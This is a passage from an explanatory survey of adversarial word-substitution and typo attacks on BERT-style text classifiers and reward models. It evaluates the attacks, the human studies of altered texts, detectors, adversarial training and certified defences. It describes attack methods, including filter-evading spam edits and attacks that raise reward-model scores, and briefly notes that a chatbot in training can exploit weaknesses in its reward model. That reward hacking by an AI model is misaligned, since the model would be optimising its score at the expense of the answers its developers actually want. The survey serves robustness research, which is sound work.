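The replacements were also rare in BERT's fine-tuning data. In the AG's News training stories, the words TextFooler removed appeared a median of 736 times, and the words it inserted appeared a median of 18 times. On Yelp the medians were 4,240 and 19. Some of BERT's errors may therefore come from the rarity of the new words rather than from a failure to handle common ones.

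### Synonyms that aren't synonyms

In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined the lists of candidate words to find the cause of bad swaps. The PWWS attack doesn't account for which sense of a word the writer meant, so its candidates for "recommend" in "I highly recommend it" include both "commend", which matches the sense, and "urge", which doesn't.

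In 4,140 news stories that PWWS altered to fool BERT, it replaced 26,600 words. Of the replacements, 20.2% matched the sense in which the original word was used, while 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense of that word. Another 3.8% were different forms of the same word, which usually broke the grammar.

They then listed the top 30 candidates that other methods would propose for words TextFooler had replaced. The table shows the average number of candidates of each kind per list.

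| Source of candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Antonym | Other form of the word | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, with the word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, with the word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Even the best source offers a true synonym for only about one word in five. However, WordNet's synonym sets are small. Its only synonym for "recommend" in the sense of praising something is "commend". Many words outside a set would still preserve the meaning of a particular sentence, but Chiang and Lee count all of them under "anything else". They also used a program to identify the sense of each original word, and such programs make mistakes. The share of acceptable candidates is therefore probably higher than the table suggests, though most candidates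 in the lists Chiang and Lee print are unrelated to the original word.

The filters don't reliably remove the invalid swaps that the lists allow. Chiang and Lee found that similarity scores for words and sentences pass many of these swaps, and that LanguageTool misses most wrong verb forms. TFAdjusted added no grammar errors by LanguageTool's count, but LanguageTool had also filtered the texts, so the result is less impressive than it looks.

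### A changed meaning with the same label

Replacing "Great" with "Gargantuan" in "Great character interaction" changes the meaning and produces a phrase no native speaker would write, but most readers would probably still take it as praise. An attack on a sentiment classifier can change a text's meaning, break its grammar and make readers suspect tampering, all without changing the correct label. Results therefore differ greatly between studies in which people label the altered texts and studies in which they judge whether the meaning has changed.

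The largest study of labels is *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023). In it, 378 people read over 3,000 reviews, some original and some altered by nine word-based attacks. All the altered reviews had fooled DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The participants labelled each review positive or negative without seeing the originals of the altered ones.

| Attack | Labels that matched the original |
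|---|---|
| None (unaltered reviews) | 88.8% |
| IGA, an evolutionary attack | 87.5% |
| Kuleshov and colleagues' greedy attack | 86.8% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% |
| FGA, a faster version of the genetic attack | 84.2% |
| PWWS | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% |
| Sememe attack with a particle swarm | 63.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% |
| CLARE | 55.4% |

Reviews altered by the first four attacks did not differ significantly from the unaltered ones. For BAE and CLARE, people did little better than guessing. BAE, CLARE and BERT-Attack all take their candidates from a masked language model.

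Across all nine attacks, 28.1% of the labels people gave to altered texts differed from the original label. Dyrmishi and colleagues treat this figure as the share of texts whose class had changed, but people also mislabeled 11.2% of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for about 17 points. The study also showed participants a balanced range of small and large alterations, so if an attack usually changes only a few words, its typical texts may keep their labels more often than these figures suggest.

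TextFooler's 85.9% and the estimate that only 4% of its successes are valid rest on different standards. Hauser and colleagues required every swap to preserve the meaning, while Dyrmishi and colleagues required only that a reader could still tell a good review from a bad one. Only the label matters for deciding whether the classifier made a mistake. By that standard, most of TextFooler's successes on reviews are real errors, and most of the doubt is about the attacks that use language models.

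This argument is much weaker for sentence pairs, where a single swap can change the correct answer. A review usually contains several clues to its verdict, so the verdict can stay the same after a few bad swaps.

Participants in the same study recognized 60.3% of the altered texts as computer-altered and picked out 52.4% of the changed words. They had read at the start of the questionnaire that a program might have replaced some words, so, unlike ordinary readers, they were looking for changes.

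Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) argue in *Elephant in the Room* that researchers should test separately whether an altered text keeps its label, since it can look almost identical to the original and still have the opposite sentiment.

They also point out that stronger attacks tend to damage the text more. To compare six attacks fairly, they tuned each one to lower a classifier's accuracy on Yelp reviews to the same levels (about 90%, 80% and 70%), then compared the quality of the texts. The three attacks that add noise to the embeddings and then pick the nearest real words mostly produced strings of unconnected words. TextFooler's texts were the best overall, and HotFlip's were close behind.

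Xu and colleagues conclude that all the attacks they tested with human judges became stronger by changing the texts' sentiment. That doesn't quite match their own results, because the judges agreed with the original label more often for the stronger settings of TextFooler and HotFlip than for the weaker ones. They sampled only 50 texts per setting, so the difference may be due to chance.

Automatic measures of quality can fail in the same way as the victim models. Xu and colleagues first measured fluency with a BERT model trained to recognize acceptable sentences, but it rated strings of unconnected words as very acceptable.

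### Whether an attacker needs good English

Critics of the attacks mostly ask for altered texts that read as well as the originals. But a person who misspells an insult to get it past a filter doesn't mind looking careless, and Morris and colleagues concede that some attackers need fewer or looser constraints. Their results suggest that an attacker still gains little by giving up grammar alone. Removing the grammar check from TFAdjusted raised its success rate by less than two points on every dataset. Giving up some of the meaning helps an attacker much more.

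How much meaning an attacker can give up depends on the attack's purpose. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that fake news and phishing emails have to convince a person after they get past the filter, so odd wording makes them fail. Their example is a fake news story in which an attack had introduced names such as "Donald Hobo". For translation, Michel and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the output loses more meaning than the source. This comparison isn't possible for a classifier, which outputs only a label.

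An altered spam message still has to contain its original link. In *ReinforceBug*, Sabir, Babar and Gaire (2021) re-tested TextBugger and TextFooler on spam emails, spam tweets, toxic comments and Yelp reviews, and counted how many web addresses the attacks had altered.

| Data | TextBugger: success, words changed | TextFooler: success, words changed | Web addresses altered (TextBugger, TextFooler) |
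|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 43.1%, 46.6% | 22.3%, 10.6% | 35.2%, 9.1% |
| Tweets | 66.0%, 24.7% | 12.7%, 11.9% | 97.7%, 99.1% |
| Toxic comments | 42.1%, 24.8% | 21.0%, 7.1% | 45.1%, 28.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 44.9%, 21.9% | 33.8%, 4.2% | 6.3%, 4.7% |

Nearly every web address in the tweets was altered, so most of those successes would be useless to a spammer. Sabir and colleagues' own attack, also named ReinforceBug, learns by trial and error which edits work and never changes web addresses. It succeeded on 15.0% of the tweets and 33.2% of the emails.

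TextBugger did far worse in Sabir and colleagues' re-test than in its developers' tests, where it changed less than 10% of the words and crowd workers still labelled about 95% of the altered texts correctly. The re-test may not have run quite the same attack. TextBugger is supposed to stop when the similarity to the original falls to 0.8, but its texts in the re-test averaged between 0.59 and 0.67. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the share of words TextBugger changed, with over 59% on average in the text but 22% to 47% in the table. Sabir and colleagues didn't ask people to judge any of the altered texts.

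A program may detect an altered text even if no person reads it closely. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) found in *DA³* that models tend to be less confident about altered texts than about ordinary ones, and that altered texts lie further from the training data. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes is likely to leave the model unsure. The researchers tested a simple check that flags any text on which the model is less confident than it is on 99% of ordinary training examples.

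The altered texts have been described as easy to detect, but many escaped detection. On sentences from film reviews, TextFooler fooled BERT 95.2% of the time, and 53.5% of all the attacked sentences both fooled BERT and went undetected. On the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, the figures were 96.7% and 58.4%.

On a third task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, TextFooler succeeded 97.6% of the time and the check caught almost nothing. That success rate is hard to interpret because TextFooler often introduces grammatical errors, and a model should change its answer when a swap makes a correct sentence ungrammatical.

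### Stored examples and fresh attacks

Researchers can tell which failures are real by having people check the altered texts before scoring models on them. Boxin Wang and colleagues did this for AdvGLUE, a 2021 benchmark that applies 14 attack methods to tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. Around 90% of the altered texts either changed the meaning or misled the human reviewers as well. The models they tested still scored far below their ordinary accuracy on the texts that passed, so invalid examples do not account for all the failures.

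A benchmark like this uses a fixed set of texts, so it takes little computation to run and compares models fairly. But its texts target particular models, and a new model may get them right without being any harder to attack. Xu and colleagues saw this when they tested BERT on texts made to fool three older classifiers. TextFooler produced the best texts of the three attacks they compared, but those texts fooled BERT least often. TextFooler changes as few words as possible and stops as soon as the target model's answer changes, so its edits work on that model and few others.

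A defence can look strong for the same reason. Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on texts with randomly chosen near-synonyms, which reduced TextFooler's success rate on AG's News from 85.0% to 52.4%. They then classified each text by adding up BERT's scores for eight randomly altered copies of it, which reduced the rate to 3.9%. But TextFooler could not query the system with this last step in place. They expect that an attacker who could would still find it difficult, but they didn't test this.

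GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B showed a similar gap in Sultana and colleagues' tests. They withstood almost all unguided edits but often failed against an attack that revised its text after each unsuccessful attempt. Some of those rewrites may have changed the correct label.

PromptRobust, published by Kaijie Zhu and colleagues in 2023, avoids part of the dispute by altering the instruction instead of the text to be judged. If the instruction is to classify a review as positive or negative, misspelling "classify" can't change the review's correct label, so the instruction only has to remain understandable. The benchmark includes misspellings, word swaps, added sentences and rewording, and the word swaps lowered models' performance the most.

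Later tests still use texts from the older attacks. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) examines language models compressed by replacing their large tables of parameters with products of smaller ones. It tests them on AdvGLUE++, a successor to AdvGLUE that includes texts from TextBugger, TextFooler and the sememe attack, using three tasks: sentiment, matching questions and sentence pairs. It measures how much accuracy drops from the original texts to the altered ones. If an alteration changes a text's correct label, a model that answers sensibly is still scored against the old label, which adds to the drop. The measure's reliability therefore depends on how well the texts were checked.

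*Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) tests Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two of Google's smaller models, on law exam questions in several languages. One test used a program to replace words with alternatives generated by BERT. Another, run only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, inserted random characters. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than its predecessor and held up relatively well under the word swaps, especially on multiple-choice questions.

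The paper calls this an adversarial test, but the program doesn't search for the swaps that do the most harm, so the results are closer to those for accidental typing errors. BERT's suggestions are also a poor choice for legal questions. If a suggestion turns "landlord" into "tenant", the correct answer may change, and a model that answers the new question correctly will then be marked wrong.

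## Spelling correction, adversarial training and proofs as defences

How good a defence looks depends on what its developers let the attacker do. A spelling corrector works against the kinds of misspelling its developers expected, and training on altered texts helps if later attacks resemble the training examples. A proof of robustness holds however cleverly the attacker searches, but the developers must first list every change the attacker may make.

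### Recognizing the misspelled word

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, put an LSTM word recognizer in front of the classifier. The recognizer receives each word as its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between, and predicts the correct word from these and the neighbouring words. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" are identical in this form, so swapping inner letters does not change the prediction.

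They trained the recognizer on film reviews whose inner letters they had swapped, dropped, added or replaced with neighbouring keys, the same four edits that their attacker could use. It knows 10,000 words and outputs "unknown" for anything else. They tried three fallbacks for unknown words:

- Leave the word as typed.
- Ask a second recognizer, trained on a larger collection of reviews, which knows about 78,000 words.
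- Replace the word with "a", which is about equally common in positive and negative reviews.

The attack tried every permitted single edit until one changed the answer. For two edits, it kept the most harmful first edit and then tried edits to the other words. It did not edit common function words or words shorter than four letters. The table shows BERT's accuracy on sentences from film reviews. "Words misread" is the recognizer's error rate when nearly every longer word contains a typo.

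| System | Words misread | Sensitivity | Ordinary accuracy | After one edit | After two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | | | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| With an open-source spelling checker | 11.2% | not given | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recognizer, unknown words left as typed | 10.2% | 30.3% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recognizer, second recognizer as fallback | 6.9% | 14.7% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
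| Recognizer, "a" as fallback | 10.6% | 11.3% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The second recognizer makes the fewest errors, but the crude fallback to "a" protects BERT slightly better. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by sensitivity, the number of different outputs the recognizer gives for a word's misspellings divided by the number of misspellings. If 40 misspellings of "beautiful" produce 12 different outputs, the sensitivity is 30%, and the attacker has 12 chances to find one that misleads the classifier. Falling back to "a" gives the wrong word but removes most of those chances.

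The fallback also removes correctly spelled words outside the recognizer's vocabulary, such as names. On a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, it lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy from 89.0% to 84.0%. Leaving unknown words as typed did not lower ordinary accuracy on this task and worked almost as well under attack.

BERT was more fragile than an older word-level LSTM, losing 44.5 points to a single edit while the LSTM lost 20.6. The LSTM treats different misspellings as the same "unknown" word, but BERT breaks them into different pieces, which gives the attacker many more distinct inputs to choose from.

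### One code for many misspellings

An attacker who can misspell every word is much harder to stop. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, let the attacker make one typo in each word without changing its first or last letter. Under these rules, "The movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 possible versions.

Their defence doesn't try to recover the original word. It gives words that are easy to confuse the same code:

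1. It takes 100,000 common words and links any two that a single typo could turn into the same string. "At" and "aunt" are linked because both can become "aut".
2. It groups linked words into clusters and replaces every word with the most common word in its cluster.
3. It gives a misspelled string the code of the most common word that it could have come from. If no word on the list fits, it hides the string from the model.
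4. BERT then trains on the encoded text in the usual way.

If "at" and "aunt" had different codes, an attacker could change the code of one of them by typing "aut". Giving both words the same code prevents this, but BERT can then no longer tell them apart. The safest version puts every chain of words linked by shared typos into one cluster, so "at" ends up with "about" although those two words share no typo. A balanced version starts with each word in its own cluster and merges clusters only while the gain in safety outweighs the loss of detail, giving common words more weight.

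Encoding reduces the millions of possible misspellings to a few inputs, and to only one for 66% of the film-review sentences. Jones and colleagues could therefore run BERT on every encoding of a text and count the text as correct only if all the answers were right. For the other systems they could only run a limited search for harmful typos, so those systems' true accuracy is probably lower than the table shows. The figures are averages over six tasks.

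| System | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under the search | Accuracy against every allowed typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 86.2% | 6.6% | not computable |
| BERT trained with random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% | not computable |
| BERT with Pruthi and colleagues' recognizer | 78.2% | 35.3% | not computable |
| BERT with the safest clusters | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| BERT with balanced clusters | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

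The balanced encoding lowers ordinary accuracy by ten points on average, and by more on some tasks, such as MNLI's sentence pairs, where accuracy fell from 84.6% to 69.1%. The guarantee also covers only typos made with letters. TextBugger's "we@k" contains a symbol, so the encoding would probably hide the word, which might change the answer.

### Flagging swapped words

Correctors and encodings for typos don't protect against correctly spelled replacements. In *RTD-Guard*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) try to detect these swaps with a model already trained to recognize words replaced by another model. Their detector hides the few most suspicious words, runs the classifier on the text with and without them, and flags the text if confidence in the original answer changes sharply. The score is the square of that change, so a fall from 0.95 to 0.40 scores about 0.30, while a fall from 0.97 to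 0.93 scores only 0.0016.

This method takes two queries and needs no altered texts for training. Zhu and colleagues report that it detects four word-swapping attacks better than earlier methods. Their threat model covers an attacker who queries the classifier, but not one who also checks each text against the detector. Such an attacker could look for replacements that the detector doesn't flag.

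### Altered texts or altered embeddings

Researchers use the name "adversarial training" for two rather different procedures. In both, the ideal is to find model parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E [ max over x′ in A(x) of L(θ; x′, y) ],

where A(x) contains the allowed alterations of a text x, y is the correct label and L is the loss. The inner part finds the most harmful alteration of each text, and the outer part trains the model to withstand it.

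With real texts, the inner part requires an attack on every training example. TextFooler needed 1,134 queries for an average IMDB review when it attacked BERT, so attacking the 25,000 training reviews once would take about 28 million queries. Because the model changes throughout training, researchers would have to repeat the attacks many times. Most used an attack that needed less computation, or made one batch of altered texts and added it to the training data. Gradient methods can speed up the search for word swaps, but Jones and colleagues point out that they don't work for typos in BERT, because a typo can change how many pieces BERT splits a word into.

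Takeru Miyato and colleagues avoided the search altogether in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) by altering the embeddings instead of the text. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings, the alteration is

r = ε · g / ‖g‖,

a step of fixed length ε in the direction that raises the loss fastest. One extra backward pass is enough to compute it. For the toy classifier, a step of length 0.5 moves "perfect" from (2, 1) to about (1.55, 0.78) and raises the loss from 0.08 to 0.13. Training on that point smooths the model around "perfect", but "spotless" is three units away at (−1, 1), so the model may still get it wrong.

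Adding noise to word embeddings during training was more a way to improve training than a defence. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) credits it with better word embeddings and less overfitting, and *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes this kind of training as implicit regularization because it adds no texts to the data. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that training on real character flips protected their model against such flips better than embedding noise did.

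### Why the findings on adversarial training conflict

Pruthi and colleagues attacked BERT with single edits, added the successful texts to its training data and retrained it, repeating the process until it stopped improving. Its accuracy against one-edit attacks rose only from 45.8% to 47.0%, and against two-edit attacks it fell from 24.6% to 20.2%. BERT had learned the training examples well but did not cope with misspellings of words it hadn't seen attacked.

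In *FireBERT*, Mein, Hartman and Morris (2020) seem to report the opposite, with training that protects against 95% of TextFooler's texts. They trained BERT on texts in which they had replaced important words with random neighbours from the counter-fitted embeddings. They tested it on stored texts, which TextFooler had made against an earlier BERT model, and against a new TextFooler attack. The table gives accuracy on MNLI. The last column comes from a separate set of 1,000 pairs, so its figures can be compared only with each other.

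| Model | Ordinary texts | Stored altered texts | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The BERT model that TextFooler had attacked | 84.3% | 2.9% | 12.7% |
| Another BERT model, trained on ordinary texts | 83.3% | 50.1% | not tested |
| BERT trained with altered texts | 82.7% | 80.0% | 31.6% |

Retraining BERT on ordinary data, with no defence, produced more than half of the improvement on stored texts. On IMDB, retraining raised accuracy on these texts from 0.2% to 82.7%, and training with altered texts added less than five points.

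Much of the disagreement about adversarial training comes from how the retrained models were tested. TextBugger's developers reported large gains without running a new attack on the retrained model. Morris and colleagues found no significant gain when they ran new attacks. HotFlip's retrained model did improve against a new attack, perhaps because it met altered stories throughout its training. Some gains also come from models learning shortcuts, as Jia and Liang's retrained model did.

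Mein and colleagues got their best result against a new attack when they also added random noise to an important word's embedding each time the model ran, and averaged over several noisy copies. Accuracy under attack reached 54.5%, but accuracy without an attack fell from 85.1% to 74.3%. The noise may have worked partly by giving TextFooler unreliable feedback, so an attacker who repeated each query and averaged the answers might do better.

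### Adversarial training in 2026

Tamber and colleagues tested several kinds of adversarial training on models that score texts. Some of these models rank search results, and others are reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. Failure is unambiguous for both kinds. For example, an attack on a reward model succeeds if an answer that people rejected, once edited, scores higher than the one they chose.

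Training penalises the model whenever an altered text scores higher than the original. The attacks that followed searched far more extensively than those of 2019, running for up to 512 steps and testing up to 256 candidates at each step. The table gives their success rates on a 3-billion-parameter reward model built from Llama 3.2. For the last column, Tamber and colleagues inserted an irrelevant sentence into the chosen answer and counted any rise in its score as a success.

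| Training | Simple letter and word edits | HotFlip swaps | Swaps proposed by a masked language model | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| HotFlip swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Noise in the embeddings | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Inserted text | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
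| All four combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training on edits helped against other edits, and embedding noise helped less, but neither reliably helped against inserted text. On a model that reorders search results, training on simple edits raised the success rate of attacks that insert sentences from 21.1% to 23.0%, while training on inserted text cut it to 0.2%. Combining the methods generally worked best, and it usually left performance on ordinary texts about the same or slightly better.

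The high success rates partly reflect the attacker's large budget. With all four methods combined, simple edits took an average of 276 steps instead of 98, counting each failure as 512 steps. An attacker with a smaller budget would fail much more often. Hundreds of word swaps might also turn a bad answer into a good one, in which case the higher score would be right.

A chatbot in training can learn to exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of giving better answers, so hardening the reward model can also improve the chatbot. When Tamber and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a hardened reward model, another language model preferred its answers 46.3% of the time, against 42.6% for the version trained with the ordinary one, a small but statistically significant difference.

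### Proving that no listed swap works

Even a thorough attack can miss a harmful combination of word substitutions. If each of ten words has five choices, counting the original, the text has 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, versions. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) used lists of similar words that gave the median IMDB review 10³¹ versions.

A simple example shows how to cover all the versions without running the classifier on any of them. Suppose the classifier adds up one score per word, all invented here, and calls a review positive if the total is above zero. The review is "Clever script, charming cast, lovely music, gentle humour, satisfying ending", and the attacker has four replacements for each word.

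| Word | Score | Lowest-scoring replacement | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| clever | 0.9 | crafty | 0.4 |
| script | 0.0 | screenplay | −0.2 |
| charming | 1.0 | cute | 0.5 |
| cast | 0.1 | players | −0.1 |
| lovely | 0.8 | pretty | 0.3 |
| music | 0.1 | soundtrack | −0.1 |
| gentle | 0.3 | mild | −0.3 |
| humour | 0.4 | jokes | 0.0 |
| satisfying | 0.9 | pleasing | 0.2 |
| ending | −0.1 | finish | −0.3 |
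| **Total** | **4.4** | | **0.4** |

Even if the attacker chooses the lowest score for every word, the total is still 0.4. Looking up 50 scores therefore proves that none of the 9,765,625 versions changes the label.

Interval bound propagation applies the same idea to a neural network one layer at a time, since a network doesn't simply add up word scores. For each number in a word's embedding, it takes the range from the lowest to the highest value among the allowed words. It then works out a range for every number in the next layer, and continues to the output. If the lowest possible score of the correct label is higher than the highest possible score of every other label, no allowed swap can change the answer.

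Each operation needs its own rule. To multiply a number between −1 and 2 by a number between 3 and 4, for example, the method computes the four products of the endpoints (−3, −4, 6 and 8) and uses the smallest and largest, −4 and 8, as the bounds. Jia and colleagues worked out such rules for the multiplications in LSTMs and for softmax, so they could bound models more complicated than CNNs.

### Why the ranges become too wide

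The ranges always contain the true values, but they can also contain many others. Suppose two synonyms have the embeddings (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the classifier adds the two numbers, so both words score 2. The method gives each number its own range of 0 to 2, so it also allows for (0, 0), which belongs to no word, and gives 0 as the lowest possible score.

Later layers make this worse because the method doesn't track how numbers depend on one another. Suppose a swap can move a number h anywhere between 1 and 3. One unit in the next layer computes h + 1, which ranges from 2 to 4, and another passes on h, which ranges from 1 to 3. Their difference is always 1, but the method treats them as independent and gets a range from 2 − 3 = −1 to 4 − 1 = 3, so it can't prove that the difference is positive. The width of the range has grown from 2 to 4, and further layers can widen it again.

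According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), the ranges grow exponentially with depth and are useless by BERT's output. Jones and colleagues say the ranges are also hard to compute, because BERT's activation functions sometimes fall as their input rises.

Jia and colleagues made the ranges narrower by training for it. They minimized

(1 − κ) · L + κ · L_max,

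where L is the ordinary loss, L_max is the highest loss the ranges allow, and κ sets the balance between them. Training begins with very narrow ranges and gradually widens them to full size. The model also learns to adjust its word embeddings so that the box around each set of synonyms contains less empty space.

When an attacker searched for harmful swaps, these models kept 75% accuracy on both IMDB and SNLI. Ordinary models kept 8% on IMDB and 41% on SNLI, and models trained with altered texts added to their data kept 35% and 71%. These figures measure accuracy against the swaps the search found, not the share of answers that Jia and colleagues had proved safe.

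Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) distinguish accuracy under attack from proven accuracy in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*. Their example is the sentence "you 've seen them a million times .", which has 2,951 versions with up to three keyboard typos. An attack tests some of these versions, an exhaustive check tests them all, and interval bounds cover them all with about as much computation as two runs of the model. The true accuracy therefore lies between proven accuracy, which can be too low, and accuracy under attack, which can be too high.

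Huang and colleagues also dealt with attackers who can change only a few characters. A box with a separate range for each position would allow every character to change at once. Their method instead takes the embedding x of the original text and the embedding p of each version with a single edit, and moves each p to x + δ(p − x), where δ is the maximum number of edits. With δ = 2, a text with two edits lies halfway between the moved points for those edits. The shape that connects all the moved points therefore contains every text with up to δ edits, and is much smaller than the box.

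### Certifying by majority vote

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) certifies BERT's robustness with a form of randomized smoothing. It classifies many copies of a text, each with words randomly replaced by synonyms, and takes the majority label. The method needs only the model's outputs, so *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) presents it as a way around the limits of interval bounds.

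The proof depends on the overlap between lists of synonyms. Suppose the system replaces every word with a random choice from that word's list of five, and the attacker changes "clever" to "ingenious". If the two lists share four words, four fifths of the random copies are the same as before, so the share labelled "positive" can fall by at most 0.20. A share of 0.85 would stay at or above 0.65, and the majority couldn't change. Two such swaps leave only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the copies unaffected. The share could then fall by 0.36, from 0.85 to 0.49, which is below half, so the proof fails. A real system estimates the shares from a sample of copies, so its guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

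The random replacements also obscure the text's meaning. In tests reported in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, SAFER's ordinary accuracy fell from 96% to 82% as its robustness increased, because its noise connected many unrelated words. The paper's own method, CISS, instead adds noise to the model's internal representation of the text. The next table gives proven accuracies for different systems and allowed changes, so it is not a ranking.

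| Method | Texts | Changes covered | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds on a small CNN (Huang and colleagues) | Film-review sentences | Up to three substituted characters | 74.9% |
| Robust encodings with BERT (Jones and colleagues) | Film-review sentences | One typo in every word | 80.7% |
| CISS | IMDB reviews | Listed word swaps | 76.45% |
| CISS | Yelp reviews | Listed word swaps | 90.58% |

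### A recent claim of 90.7%

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, limit how sharply the output can respond to a change in the embeddings. If M_j is the steepest possible slope for input number j, T_jk is the greatest possible curvature for the pair j and k, and a swap changes number j by δ_j, then the output changes by at most

Σ M_j |δ_j| + ½ Σ T_jk |δ_j| |δ_k|.

Training keeps both M and T small. Suppose there is one input number, the slope limit is 0.4, the curvature limit is 0.2, and a swap moves the number by 3. The formula then gives a bound of 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1. But if the slope never exceeds 0.4 between the old and new values, the output can't change by more than 1.2. The curvature term only loosens the bound, so any benefit from including it must come from its effect on training.

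Bouri and colleagues report "90.7% certified robust accuracy" for a CNN on Yahoo! Answers, about 23 points ahead of an earlier method that limits only the slope. That figure measures accuracy under a particle-swarm attack on 1,000 questions the model had first classified correctly, not the share of answers proven robust. The model's ordinary accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 72.6% for a normally trained one, so it would answer about 57% of all questions correctly under attack.

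The lead over the earlier method, which scored 67.3%, is uncertain too. If that score also covers only questions classified correctly before the attack, the earlier method would get about 49% of all questions right. If it covers all questions, the earlier method is ahead. Every other defence in the comparison has lower accuracy under attack than ordinary accuracy, which is consistent with scores that cover all questions, but the paper defines accuracy under attack the same way for every method.

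### Swaps that are not on the list

These proofs hold only for changes on the allowed list. In the ten-word review, suppose an attacker replaces "gentle" with "soft", which isn't on the list and scores −0.8. With the worst listed choice for every other word, the total falls from 0.4 to −0.1 and the label changes, even though the proof was correct for the listed words. Bouri and colleagues say it is often unrealistic to assume that a defender knows the attacker's synonyms.

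A longer list of allowed word swaps isn't always better. Jia and colleagues based their list on the swaps allowed in Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack, which come from counter-fitted embeddings and so include many words that are not true synonyms. If a list contains words that reverse a review's verdict, a model that never changes its answer will be provably wrong on some versions of the review.

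Proofs about word swaps also don't cover inserted sentences or rearranged syntax. Jones and colleagues expect their encodings could handle synonyms as well as typos, but they consider insertions and rearrangements harder and leave them to future work.

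## What the attacks revealed about how the models read

A proof of robustness covers only the changes that researchers specified. To predict which other changes will fool a model, they need to know why it fails. A successful attack doesn't identify the reason, because different problems can produce the same wrong answer. The model may overlook important words, rely on a pattern that happened to hold in its training data, or receive a poor representation of the text. Researchers designed controlled tests to distinguish these causes.

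### Questions cut down to a word or two

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) deleted the words that mattered least to a model, whereas most attacks change the words that matter most. Their method, input reduction, uses the gradient to find the least important word, removes it, and repeats these steps as long as the prediction stays the same. A beam search tries several orders of deletion to find the shortest input that keeps the prediction.

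A model correctly answered the SQuAD question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was cut to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

The next table covers SQuAD, SNLI and the picture-question dataset VQA. Feng and colleagues shortened the question or hypothesis and left the passage, premise or picture intact. Human scores are F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for SNLI and VQA.

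| Task | Average words left | People, full text | People, shortened text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| SNLI, entailment | 1.50 (all SNLI pairs) | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| SNLI, neutral | | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| SNLI, contradiction | | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| VQA | 2.30 | 76.1 | 40.6 |

The models' confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. People's results on SNLI are harder to interpret, because someone who can't tell what the remaining words mean may choose "neutral" by default and be right.

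A remnant such as "did" is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's confidence mainly shows that it never learned to give low confidence on such input. The first deletion can be more revealing. One passage says where two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practiced. In the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", "Broncos" was the least important word to the model. Without that word, the question no longer specifies a team, but the model's answer and confidence hardly changed.

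Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Overfitting doesn't seem to be the cause, because versions of the model saved early in training behaved in the same way. They then trained the models further to maximize

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃)),

where f is the model's probability, x an ordinary example with the correct answer y, and x̃ a shortened example. H is the entropy, which is highest when the model considers all answers equally likely, and λ sets its weight. The average SQuAD remnant grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions.

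### Relying on the wrong words

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, measured which words a model relied on and used the results to design attacks. Their measure, integrated gradients, compares the question's embeddings x with those of an empty question x′. The credit for the i-th number in x is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

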